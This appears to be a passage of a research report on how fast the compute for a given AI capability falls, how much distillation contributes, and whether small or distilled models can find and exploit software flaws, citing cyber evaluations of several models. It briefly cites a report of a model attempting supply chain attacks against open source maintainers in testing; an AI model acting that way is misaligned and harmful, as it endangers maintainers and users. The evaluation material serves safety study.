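Search is probably least useful when the model has no cue for what to look for. An engineer who has read about a rare valve fault may suspect it after noticing one odd pressure reading. A model that never stored that fault can find it by searching for the reading, but only if it flags the reading as odd. Large models should have an advantage over small ones here, even with the same tools.

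Longer reasoning helps much less with facts. Li compared 30 pairs in which the same or a closely related model answered with and without a reasoning trace. Reasoning raised the score in 18 pairs, and the average gain was 2.3 points, about as much as making the model 40% larger. The gain was greatest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared in tier 7. Reasoning can apparently help a model retrieve a partly learned fact or rule out a bad guess, but it can't recover a fact the model never learned.

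### Long tasks and unusual situations

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. Two models that score almost the same on short questions could therefore perform very differently on a task that takes a day.

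It's unclear how much that reliability depends on size. Nanbeige4.3-33B solved five times as many of the October 2026 command-line tasks as Qwen3.8-27B, a model of similar size, so most of that difference must come from training. The gap between both models and the best one could also come from training, since leading models not only have more parameters but also get far more compute and better data.

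A fairer test would hold training compute fixed and vary the model's size. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) calls a skill "capacity-hungry" if, for the same compute, the best model for it has more parameters and less training data than the usual optimum, and "data-hungry" in the opposite case. Recall of rare facts should be capacity-hungry. Long tasks could be either, depending on whether they mostly require careful procedure or a lot of background knowledge.

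Size probably matters more in unusual situations, because handling them often requires recalling something that few documents mention. A small model may write ordinary code as well as a large one but fail on an obscure library or a rare error message. Documentation can close part of that gap if the model can find it. The practical details of laboratory work or a cyberattack may be harder to look up, especially those that experts seldom write down, but a large model can't easily learn those from text either.

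## How fast is the compute for a given capability falling, and how much of that is distillation?

A small model with a given capability can still take a great deal of compute to train. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Estimates of this fall range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI.

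### The threefold estimate

The lowest of these figures comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula for the loss, L:

L = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The factors q_N and q_D measure how efficiently developers use parameters and data. If q_D doubles, a developer needs half as much data for the same result. Ho and colleagues assumed both factors grow at a steady yearly rate, and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year.

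The figure was always uncertain, and Epoch AI's 2026 review of such estimates gives it a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula treats all laboratories as equally efficient in any given year. In reality, a laboratory decides how much data to use after seeing how well its methods work. In controlled experiments, β, which describes how much extra data helps, is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. A fit that understates the benefit of extra data will attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

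Whitfill roughly calculates that the fit could overstate the growth rate ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13%. But the two values of β could differ for other reasons, and the fit could instead understate growth if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data. In Whitfill's simulation, a true growth rate of 45% a year was estimated at anywhere from 16.5% to 93%, depending on how data use and the quality of methods were correlated.

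### The cheapest model at each level

The 2024 study also left out post-training and ended before reasoning models appeared. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) covers the two years that followed. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each of 13 score thresholds, Scher listed every model that had reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model that reached it. Scher then fitted a straight line to those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, to estimate how much the compute needed to reach the threshold fell each year. The highest threshold, 65 points, had only one such model, so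 Scher could not fit a line.

| Index score reached | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute (factor) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 70 |
| 15 | 6 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | 16.6 |
| 35 | 5 | 25.9 |
| 40 | 6 | 16.5 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 55 | 2 | 11.3 |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7 |

The median is a 16-fold fall per year, so the compute halves about every three months. Scher also took a weighted average of the logarithms, giving no weight to thresholds of 50 and above because they had so few models. That gave a 57-fold fall per year, the "60×" of the title, or a halving every two months. The median is the safer summary because the average depends heavily on the 45-point threshold, without which the same weights would give about 25-fold.

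Scher's overall estimate, which also took earlier research into account, was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including a 10% allowance for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, has 30 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion of them for each token. Its training took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one-eleventh as much, and it did better on the benchmarks. If the compute required falls 57-fold a year, an elevenfold drop should take about seven months. At 16-fold a year, it should take more than ten months.

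The pair therefore fits the faster rate, but it's a weak test because Scher chose the two models partly for being near the record for efficiency when they came out. Their base versions are more informative. They scored about the same before post-training, so changes to pretraining were apparently enough to save most of the compute. The newer model scored higher after it learned to write reasoning traces, and it wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index.

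### Outliers, tuning and longer answers

One critic of Scher's analysis suspected that the results came mostly from Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. Almost any later model would look efficient next to them. When Scher repeated the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim.

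The worry behind it is still partly justified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and passed the same 45-point threshold with what Epoch AI estimates was far less compute. Training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Companies also don't disclose how much compute many leading models used. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and a trend line starting from o1 would be less steep.

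The same critic thought that a method with such erratic results couldn't be reliable. Removing a single model can change the estimated yearly fall at the 10-point threshold from 70-fold to either 1.15-fold or 10 million-fold. With less certain compute estimates included, the fall at the 50-point threshold is more than 10¹⁶-fold. Scher agreed that nobody should trust any particular number, but pointed out that most versions of the analysis gave between 10-fold and 100-fold, well above the old figure of threefold. This is a reasonable defense of the direction of the result but a weaker one of its size, because all the versions draw on the same data. The method also looks for the lowest compute at each level, so any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated can produce a falsely low minimum. Early drafts gave about 200-fold because of two such errors, which Scher later corrected.

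Scher acknowledged that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and to have seen the questions, and called these important limitations. Their effect could be large, because much of the advantage of newer base models disappeared when older ones got the same practice.

They disagreed more about reasoning models. The critic argued that training compute is no longer a good measure of the resources needed for a result if the newer model must write far more text to reach it. Scher replied that running costs hardly matter for catastrophic risk because they are small next to the budgets of many bad actors, and cited a paper in which language models produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each. This argument is persuasive for an attacker who needs one exploit, but less so for long projects that run many copies of a model for weeks.

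### Record-setting and typical models

The difference between threefold and sixtyfold partly reflects which models researchers study. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to split each model's MMLU-Pro score into parts due to training compute, release period, developer and everything else specific to that model.

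The part that all developers shared improved 7.5-fold between the earliest and latest periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the old estimate. But in the 26 months after a model first scored 15%, corrected for guessing, in January 2023, the least compute used to reach that score fell 50-fold among ten major developers (about 6-fold a year) and almost 8,000-fold when the researchers included small ones (about 60-fold a year).

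The records fell so much faster because models differ enormously in efficiency. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. The more models companies release, the less compute the most efficient one is likely to need. The records, which Scher used, are a better guide to what a skilled developer could do, while the shared rate is a better guide to what an ordinary developer can expect.

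Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the things that can make one developer more efficient than another. Distillation could therefore explain some of the gap between the records and the shared trend, but their data don't show which models had teachers.

Efficiency mattered much less for the best models. Training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period and accounted for 80–90% of the leading models' performance. Catch-up progress can therefore be rapid even if the frontier advances mainly because companies build bigger clusters.

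### Scher's forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher also predicted that a year later, the model that reached 65 with the least training compute would have used around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic forecast a similar 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but thought that this kind of measurement exaggerates real progress.

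The prediction can't be settled exactly, because a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a harder version, and VentureBeat reports that the top models scored 50 or less on it instead of 73. Artificial Analysis then shifted the index toward longer tasks in June 2026 and revised it again in early September, weeks before the forecast's deadline.

If all scores had shrunk by the same proportion, 65 on the old index would be about 45 on its first replacement. The equivalent is probably a little lower, since harder tests usually lower weaker models' scores more. LLMBase's *Model Comparison* gives 43.5 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in April 2026. LLMBase doesn't name the index version, but it was presumably the one in use that spring, since Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* puts the same model at 32 on a later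 version. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B therefore seems to have come close to the required level, and may have reached it.

Alibaba does not appear to have published the model's training data, but the 6ND rule limits how much compute it could plausibly have used. With 3 billion active parameters, the model would fall inside Scher's interval unless it trained on more than about 105 trillion tokens, three times the largest amount in the European Commission's examples. It would have matched the central forecast with only about 11 trillion tokens. If the model used as much compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the compute needed for this capability had fallen fivefold in six and a half months, a rate of about 18-fold a year. To match the central forecast, it would have had to fall another fourfold by September.

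The answer therefore probably lies within the forecast's interval, but that interval spanned a factor of 100, and it is unclear whether the central estimate was right. The new versions of the index may also favor recent models. LLMBase lists a December 2025 variant of DeepSeek-V3.2 at only 29.4 overall, although the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on GPQA, by 87.1% to 84.1%, and on a set of difficult expert questions.

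Qwen3.8-27B is not evidence of a fall in training compute. It almost certainly passed the required level in August, when it scored 52, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. But it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, so if it trained on 36 trillion tokens, its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's did.

### Falling prices

Companies publish prices far more often than training compute, so price trends rest on better data. But a price reflects what the seller spends to run the model, plus a profit or minus a subsidy, and all of these can change when training compute doesn't.

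Compute can fall while the price rises, as Scher's two Qwen models show. The newer one took one-eleventh as much compute to train. By the 2N rule, it also used only about a third as much compute to generate its answers to the index, because so few of its parameters are active. But at the prices Scher thought most representative, those answers cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model's, because the newer model generated far more tokens and the companies hosting it charged more for each one.

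Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) accounted for longer answers in *The Price of Progress* by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The threefold yearly fall cited earlier is their estimate for open-weight models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. They chose open-weight models because many companies can host them, which leaves little room for profit. They count distillation as part of the remaining fall, along with better data and better model designs.

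Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. About half of the apparent progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per question.

A newer Epoch AI study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), found a faster fall. It tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with one of OpenAI's reasoning models cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

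The price of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors arrive, so part of the fall would reflect competition rather than better technology. One reader asked how much of the rest comes from AI companies selling at a loss, and another pointed out that real work also involves retries and human checks, whose cost may fall much more slowly. Epoch AI has cautioned that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured saving may not carry over to ordinary use.

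Prices can fall because developers use more compute for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute, through distillation or by training a small model for longer.

### Better algorithms, better data or better teachers

Ho and colleagues' estimate for training compute, Gundlach and colleagues' adjusted estimate for prices, and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are all three- or fourfold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the similarity of the training and price figures as a sign that they agree, and pools them. In the February 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence.

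According to Byrnes, running costs fall mainly because of distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then reach levels of quality that used to require a large model. Prices would fall this way even if the learning algorithms stayed the same. This mechanism is certainly real, and it makes pooling the two figures risky. But Byrnes doesn't measure how much of the threefold fall it explains, and describes the essay as quick work by a non-expert. Better data and designs that activate fewer parameters would also make small models cheaper at a given quality.

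Byrnes thinks the core algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes two big one-time changes, the switch to the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and a 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and training tokens. Among the other changes, activating only some parameters for each token reduced compute perhaps threefold, five other well-known changes together less than 1.5-fold, and newer techniques perhaps twofold, which multiplies to about ninefold.

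Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, attributes most of the improvement to data. Millidge argues that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better because its training data are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that people test. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still do better on things like obscure forum posts from 2008. This fits the finding that small models have improved at reasoning but not at recalling rare facts.

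Millidge and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to, because much of the new data comes from other models. A developer gets better data whether an expert or a larger model writes out the solution to a physics problem, and the solution would have the same effect either way on the student and on any estimate of catch-up progress. If the larger model writes it, though, the improvement is also distillation, and it depends on somebody having built that model.

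A third explanation is that some algorithms bring large gains only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, another study led by Gundlach, compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at different amounts of training compute. Epoch AI reports that the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the trend gives a more than 20,000-fold advantage, nearly all of it from the Transformer and the 2022 correction. An estimate that assumes steady progress would record new gains each year as companies trained larger models, even if nobody had invented anything since.

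The extrapolation is very long, since the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The researchers also measured loss, which may miss much of the effect of better data on benchmark scores. Still, the explanation fits the 2024 estimate, which covers the years when both changes happened. It fits Scher's results much less well, because leading developers were already using Transformers and knew about the correction by 2023. Also, a developer who reaches an old score with less compute is moving away from the scale at which these gains are largest. Most of the recent catch-up must have come from something else, and data and distillation are the obvious candidates.

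Epoch AI's review accepts that both data and scale matter but is not fully convinced by the numbers. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, developers would have become about a million times more efficient over that period, which is hard to believe given the differences between the two models' designs. The review considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. Its example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction if the teacher already exists, but training both models would take 103% of the teacher's compute.

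### Whether to count distilled models

Researchers disagree about whether distilled models belong in the data. In a 2025 study based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because they wanted to relate a model's capability to the compute of its final training run, which doesn't include the compute a teacher adds. They estimated that the compute for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with results from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on the family of models used for calibration. A more direct method, similar to Scher's, gave a median of about tenfold a year.

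Scher calls the exclusion unprincipled because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones, so a measure of how quickly others catch up should include that help. Scher concedes that this help depends on access to the existing models, which a company can cut off.

Whether to include distilled models depends on what is being estimated. Ho and colleagues' choice to exclude them makes sense for estimating how much improved methods would help someone reach a new capability, where no stronger teacher exists. Scher is right to include them when estimating the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, as long as nobody uses the result to predict the compute needed to reach a capability first.

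To see how much distillation contributes, Ho and colleagues compared estimates with and without distilled models in an appendix, and got similar results. This is only weak evidence that distillation is unimportant because, as they note, public information often doesn't reveal whether a developer used it, so the supposedly undistilled group probably contains many distilled models. Even a developer that avoids distillation may train on web pages full of chatbot answers, as DeepSeek did.

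### Splitting up a 600-fold saving

GPT-2 is a simpler case. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train it in 2019. Seven years later, his nanochat project trained a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The training took three hours on eight H100 chips and cost $73, about 600 times less, which works out to a 2.5-fold fall each year. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown of the saving. Because the effects of the causes multiply, the table gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

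| Cause | Saving | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | 25% |
| Software better suited to the chips | 2.5-fold | 14% |
| Better data | 8-fold | 33% |
| All four together | 600-fold | 100% |

Only the hardware figure is based on a separate estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys has grown about 30% a year, or roughly sixfold over seven years. Byrnes chose the other three figures to be plausible and to multiply to the right total. A split of tenfold for algorithms and fourfold for data would fit just as well.

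Cheaper chips and better use of them don't change how many operations training takes. On Byrnes's figures, training compute fell only 40-fold (5 × 8), or about 1.7-fold a year, far below Scher's estimates. The rates aren't directly comparable, because GPT-2's abilities are very modest and one inexpensive project isn't necessarily the cheapest possible. But both models were pretrained on web pages, carefully selected educational ones for nanochat and ones that Reddit users had linked to for GPT-2. The slower fall is what one would expect if catch-up progress is much slower for projects that learn mainly from web text than for those that learn from strong teachers.

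Such a breakdown can easily include the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them reduces the speed of its chips from 60% of peak to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They might reasonably call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who counted the new chips at 60% has already included it. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's fourfold figure contains some double counting of this kind.

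### Experiments that could separate the causes

More data on released models probably won't settle the matter, because developers choose their compute, methods and training data together. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Millidge proposes a simple version that would train models with 2022 and 2025 methods, each on 2022 and 2025 data, using the same compute.

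To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would have to divide the newer data further. One set could contain only text written by people, another could add solutions by human experts, and a third could replace those solutions with a strong model's answers to the same problems. The human-written text should date from before late 2022, when chatbot text began to spread across the web. Researchers would also have to avoid using a strong model to select the best pages, because its selections could pass some of its abilities on to the student even if people wrote every page.

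The separate savings from new methods and new data might not account for the total. Suppose new methods cut compute threefold on old data, new data cut it fourfold with old methods, and both together cut it 20-fold. The separate savings multiply to only 12, and the remaining factor of 1.7 comes from using both together. Some gains grow with scale, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with different amounts of compute. They would also need private tests to keep practice on familiar benchmarks from counting as progress. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10²² FLOP would cost about $14,000, so a university could afford a few dozen. Runs large enough to produce current reasoning skills would cost far more.

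The most direct test of Byrnes's explanation would be to train identical students on the same prompts, with answers from the best models of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the students improved with each newer teacher about as fast as small models have in practice, better teachers would be enough to explain the trend. If they improved much more slowly, most of the fall in compute would have to come from methods and data that a developer could use without a teacher.

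## Do small and distilled models have dangerous capabilities?

Estimates of catch-up progress rely mostly on scores from exams, mathematics problems and programming tasks. A model that programs well will probably also be better at finding flaws in programs. But none of these benchmarks involves breaking into computer systems, and they are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

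Direct tests of dangerous abilities cover small models very unevenly. The clearest public results for small models are on spotting a flaw in a short piece of code, which is only one part of hacking. Government institutes run much more demanding tests, but mainly on open-weight models that are among the world's largest. The most direct evidence on distillation comes from an experiment OpenAI published in November 2026.

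### Spotting a flaw that someone has already found

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organizations to help them find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether much cheaper models could repeat some of this work. Fort works for AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort extracted the functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) containing the OpenBSD flaw and a flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, and asked eight models to look for security problems. The models got one attempt and no tools. Fort later gave some of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times to see whether they would recognize that it was safe.

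| Model | Parameters, total and active | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw, Fort's grade | Repaired FreeBSD code judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion, 3.6 billion | Found | C | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion, all | Found | B+ | Not reported |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion, all | Found | F | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion, 5.1 billion | Found | A+ | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion, 37 billion | Found | B− | 0 of 3 |

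All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, which Fort considers straightforward. The OpenBSD flaw depends on subtle arithmetic, and only gpt-oss-120b explained it in full. That model takes little compute to run because it activates few parameters, but it isn't small, with three times as many parameters as Epoch AI thought an RTX 5090 could hold. The three models in the table that would fit on such a card all missed the main cause of the OpenBSD flaw, and Qwen3 32B described the code as secure.

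Larger models did not reliably do better, though. Fort also gave more than 25 models harmless code that looks like it has a textbook flaw. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B recognized that it was harmless, while gpt-oss-120b and many large closed models did not. The code came from a well-known public benchmark, so some models may have seen it in training.

Finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack. When Fort described FreeBSD's protections and asked whether an attacker could exploit the flaw, the models generally reasoned well, but none proposed the step Mythos had used to overcome the main practical obstacle. Several proposed alternatives, which Fort did not check. He says the experiments do not show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw by themselves.

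### Why finding a flaw is harder than confirming it

People often took Fort's result to mean more than this, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes. Fort had not shown that a cheap model, given a large program and asked for security problems, could find the same flaws that Mythos found.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test closer to that situation. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and eight attempts to find it. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. In 80 attempts, they named the right function as their main finding only three times, and none of those answers was complete.

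The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the function with the flaw. The three closed models recognized the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts, and Qwen did so in seven of eight. The OpenBSD flaw was still difficult. Gemini missed it every time, and DeepSeek described parts of it correctly but concluded that the code was safe.

None of these models is small, so the test shows more about the task than about small models. Whoever extracts the right function has already done most of the searching. A whole file contains many other places to look, and a large program can have hundreds of thousands of files.

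False alarms make the search harder still. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions has a serious flaw. A model that always flags the flawed function, but also flags 20% of the sound ones, will produce about 2,000 false alarms and one real finding. If a tester shows it only the flawed function, the same model looks perfect. To keep the false alarms down to ten, it could wrongly flag only one sound function in a thousand. In Fort's test, gpt-oss-20b wrongly flagged the repaired function all three times.

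It's also hard to say how much better Mythos is on this point. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that Anthropic reported how often outside experts agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model flagged code that was fine.

An attacker who can write working exploits can use them to discard false alarms, because an exploit for a flaw that doesn't exist will fail. A model's ability to write exploits therefore also affects how well it can find real flaws. This is one reason to be careful about inferring from Fort's results that small models are nearly as dangerous as Mythos.

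Software around the model can make up for some of its weaknesses. Fort argues that this software matters more than the model. Fort's company sells such software and so has an interest in that conclusion, but Semgrep's results independently support part of it. Semgrep did better when it first used ordinary program analysis to pick out suspicious places in the code and then had a model examine them. AISLE has since built a simple pipeline that it says finds one of the flaws Mythos found, without any hint about where to look, although the pipeline did less well on flaws that AISLE had found earlier.

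*Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, provides one of the few results for a model that runs on a laptop. SRLabs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion, to review a financial app and a voting app. With the right supporting software, the model reported about as many problems as Claude Opus 4.6 and the much larger open model GLM-5, including some that they missed. The findings may still have differed in accuracy or seriousness. SRLabs also found that local models worked best in combination with large cloud models.

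Low prices also allow many attempts. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports results from XBOW, a company that automates hacking tests. By August 2026, mid-priced models could complete most moderately complex tasks, which they had lost track during six months earlier. Running a cheap model for longer sometimes produced better results than running the best model.

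Johnson calls these "smaller models", but they include Claude Opus 4.7 and the very large GLM-5.2. The same approach could work for truly small models if they have some chance of success. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts, but more attempts won't help a model that lacks an essential skill.

### Learning to attack from defensive work

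OpenAI measured how much a student model's hacking ability depends on seeing the teacher's full reasoning traces. The company's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents the experiment as a reason for hiding those traces from customers, who see only summaries.

The fullest account of the results is *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A teacher model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another on the full traces. It then gave both copies a small amount of reinforcement learning.

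OpenAI tested the students before and after this last step. One of the tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model can find flaws. The table gives the students' scores when they were allowed to write the most, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

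| Test | Stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The full traces helped on both tests, even though the teacher had done only permitted work. OpenAI concludes that a large collection of such traces can teach skills beyond the original tasks. This is plausible, because attackers and defenders both need to understand how a flaw works. The finding means that a teacher's refusal to write exploits is not enough to stop students from learning to write them.

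With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the order reversed. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Perhaps the latter had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Such a limit would matter to someone who wants cheap answers, but an attacker could raise it.

Reinforcement learning helped even more than full traces did. On both tests, the student trained only on summaries did better after reinforcement learning than the student trained on full traces did before it. OpenAI used only a small amount of reinforcement learning, so someone who can't get full traces could recover at least part of the lost performance by training further.

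Both students had learned from the teacher, so the comparison doesn't measure the total benefit of distillation. Measuring that would require a third copy trained with the same reinforcement learning but no teacher. Full traces are also longer than summaries, so some of their advantage might come from the extra text. OpenAI used only one starting model and one training recipe, and plans to test others. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) gives the student's size, so the experiment is evidence about distilled models, but not necessarily about small ones.

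The students were still far behind the best models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026). The 64-point gap is approximate because test settings can change these scores considerably. More traces or more reinforcement learning might have narrowed it.

### Tests of very large open models

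Government institutes usually test whichever open-weight model looks strongest at the time, and none of those models is small. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it.

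AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so success on them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

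In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well behind the newest closed models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the overall scores. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three harder simulated networks.

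| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench, run by CAISI | 21.4% | Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking puzzles, run by CAISI | 39.3% | Mythos Preview 65.6%, GPT-5.5 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Preliminary tests by UK AISI and CAISI | 32.2% | Average of leading US models 76.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks, run by AISI | About equal | Claude Mythos 5 |

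Closed models improved suddenly in the spring of 2026, so a model that is only a few months behind them can score much lower. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but its ExploitBench score was less than half of Mythos Preview's.

We can't infer from these results how a model with 20 or 30 billion parameters would do. Such models probably trail the large open ones on long attacks, judging by Qwen3.8-27B's low score on the newest command-line tasks. But Nanbeige4.3-33B did much better on those tasks, so the right training might produce a small model that is surprisingly good at hacking. The institutes could find out fairly cheaply by running their existing tests on the best models that fit on a home graphics card, giving each model tools and many attempts.

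The small model may not matter much to an attacker with some money, who can rent computers to run a larger one. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at the simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and as little as $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both large open models. A small model would be more useful to people who want to work offline or avoid leaving records with a hosting company.

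### Biological weapons and autonomy

Very little public evidence exists on whether small models could seriously help with biological weapons. Even for large open models, the available tests measure quite different things. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but scored only whether it answered and in how much detail, so long, wrong answers could score highly.

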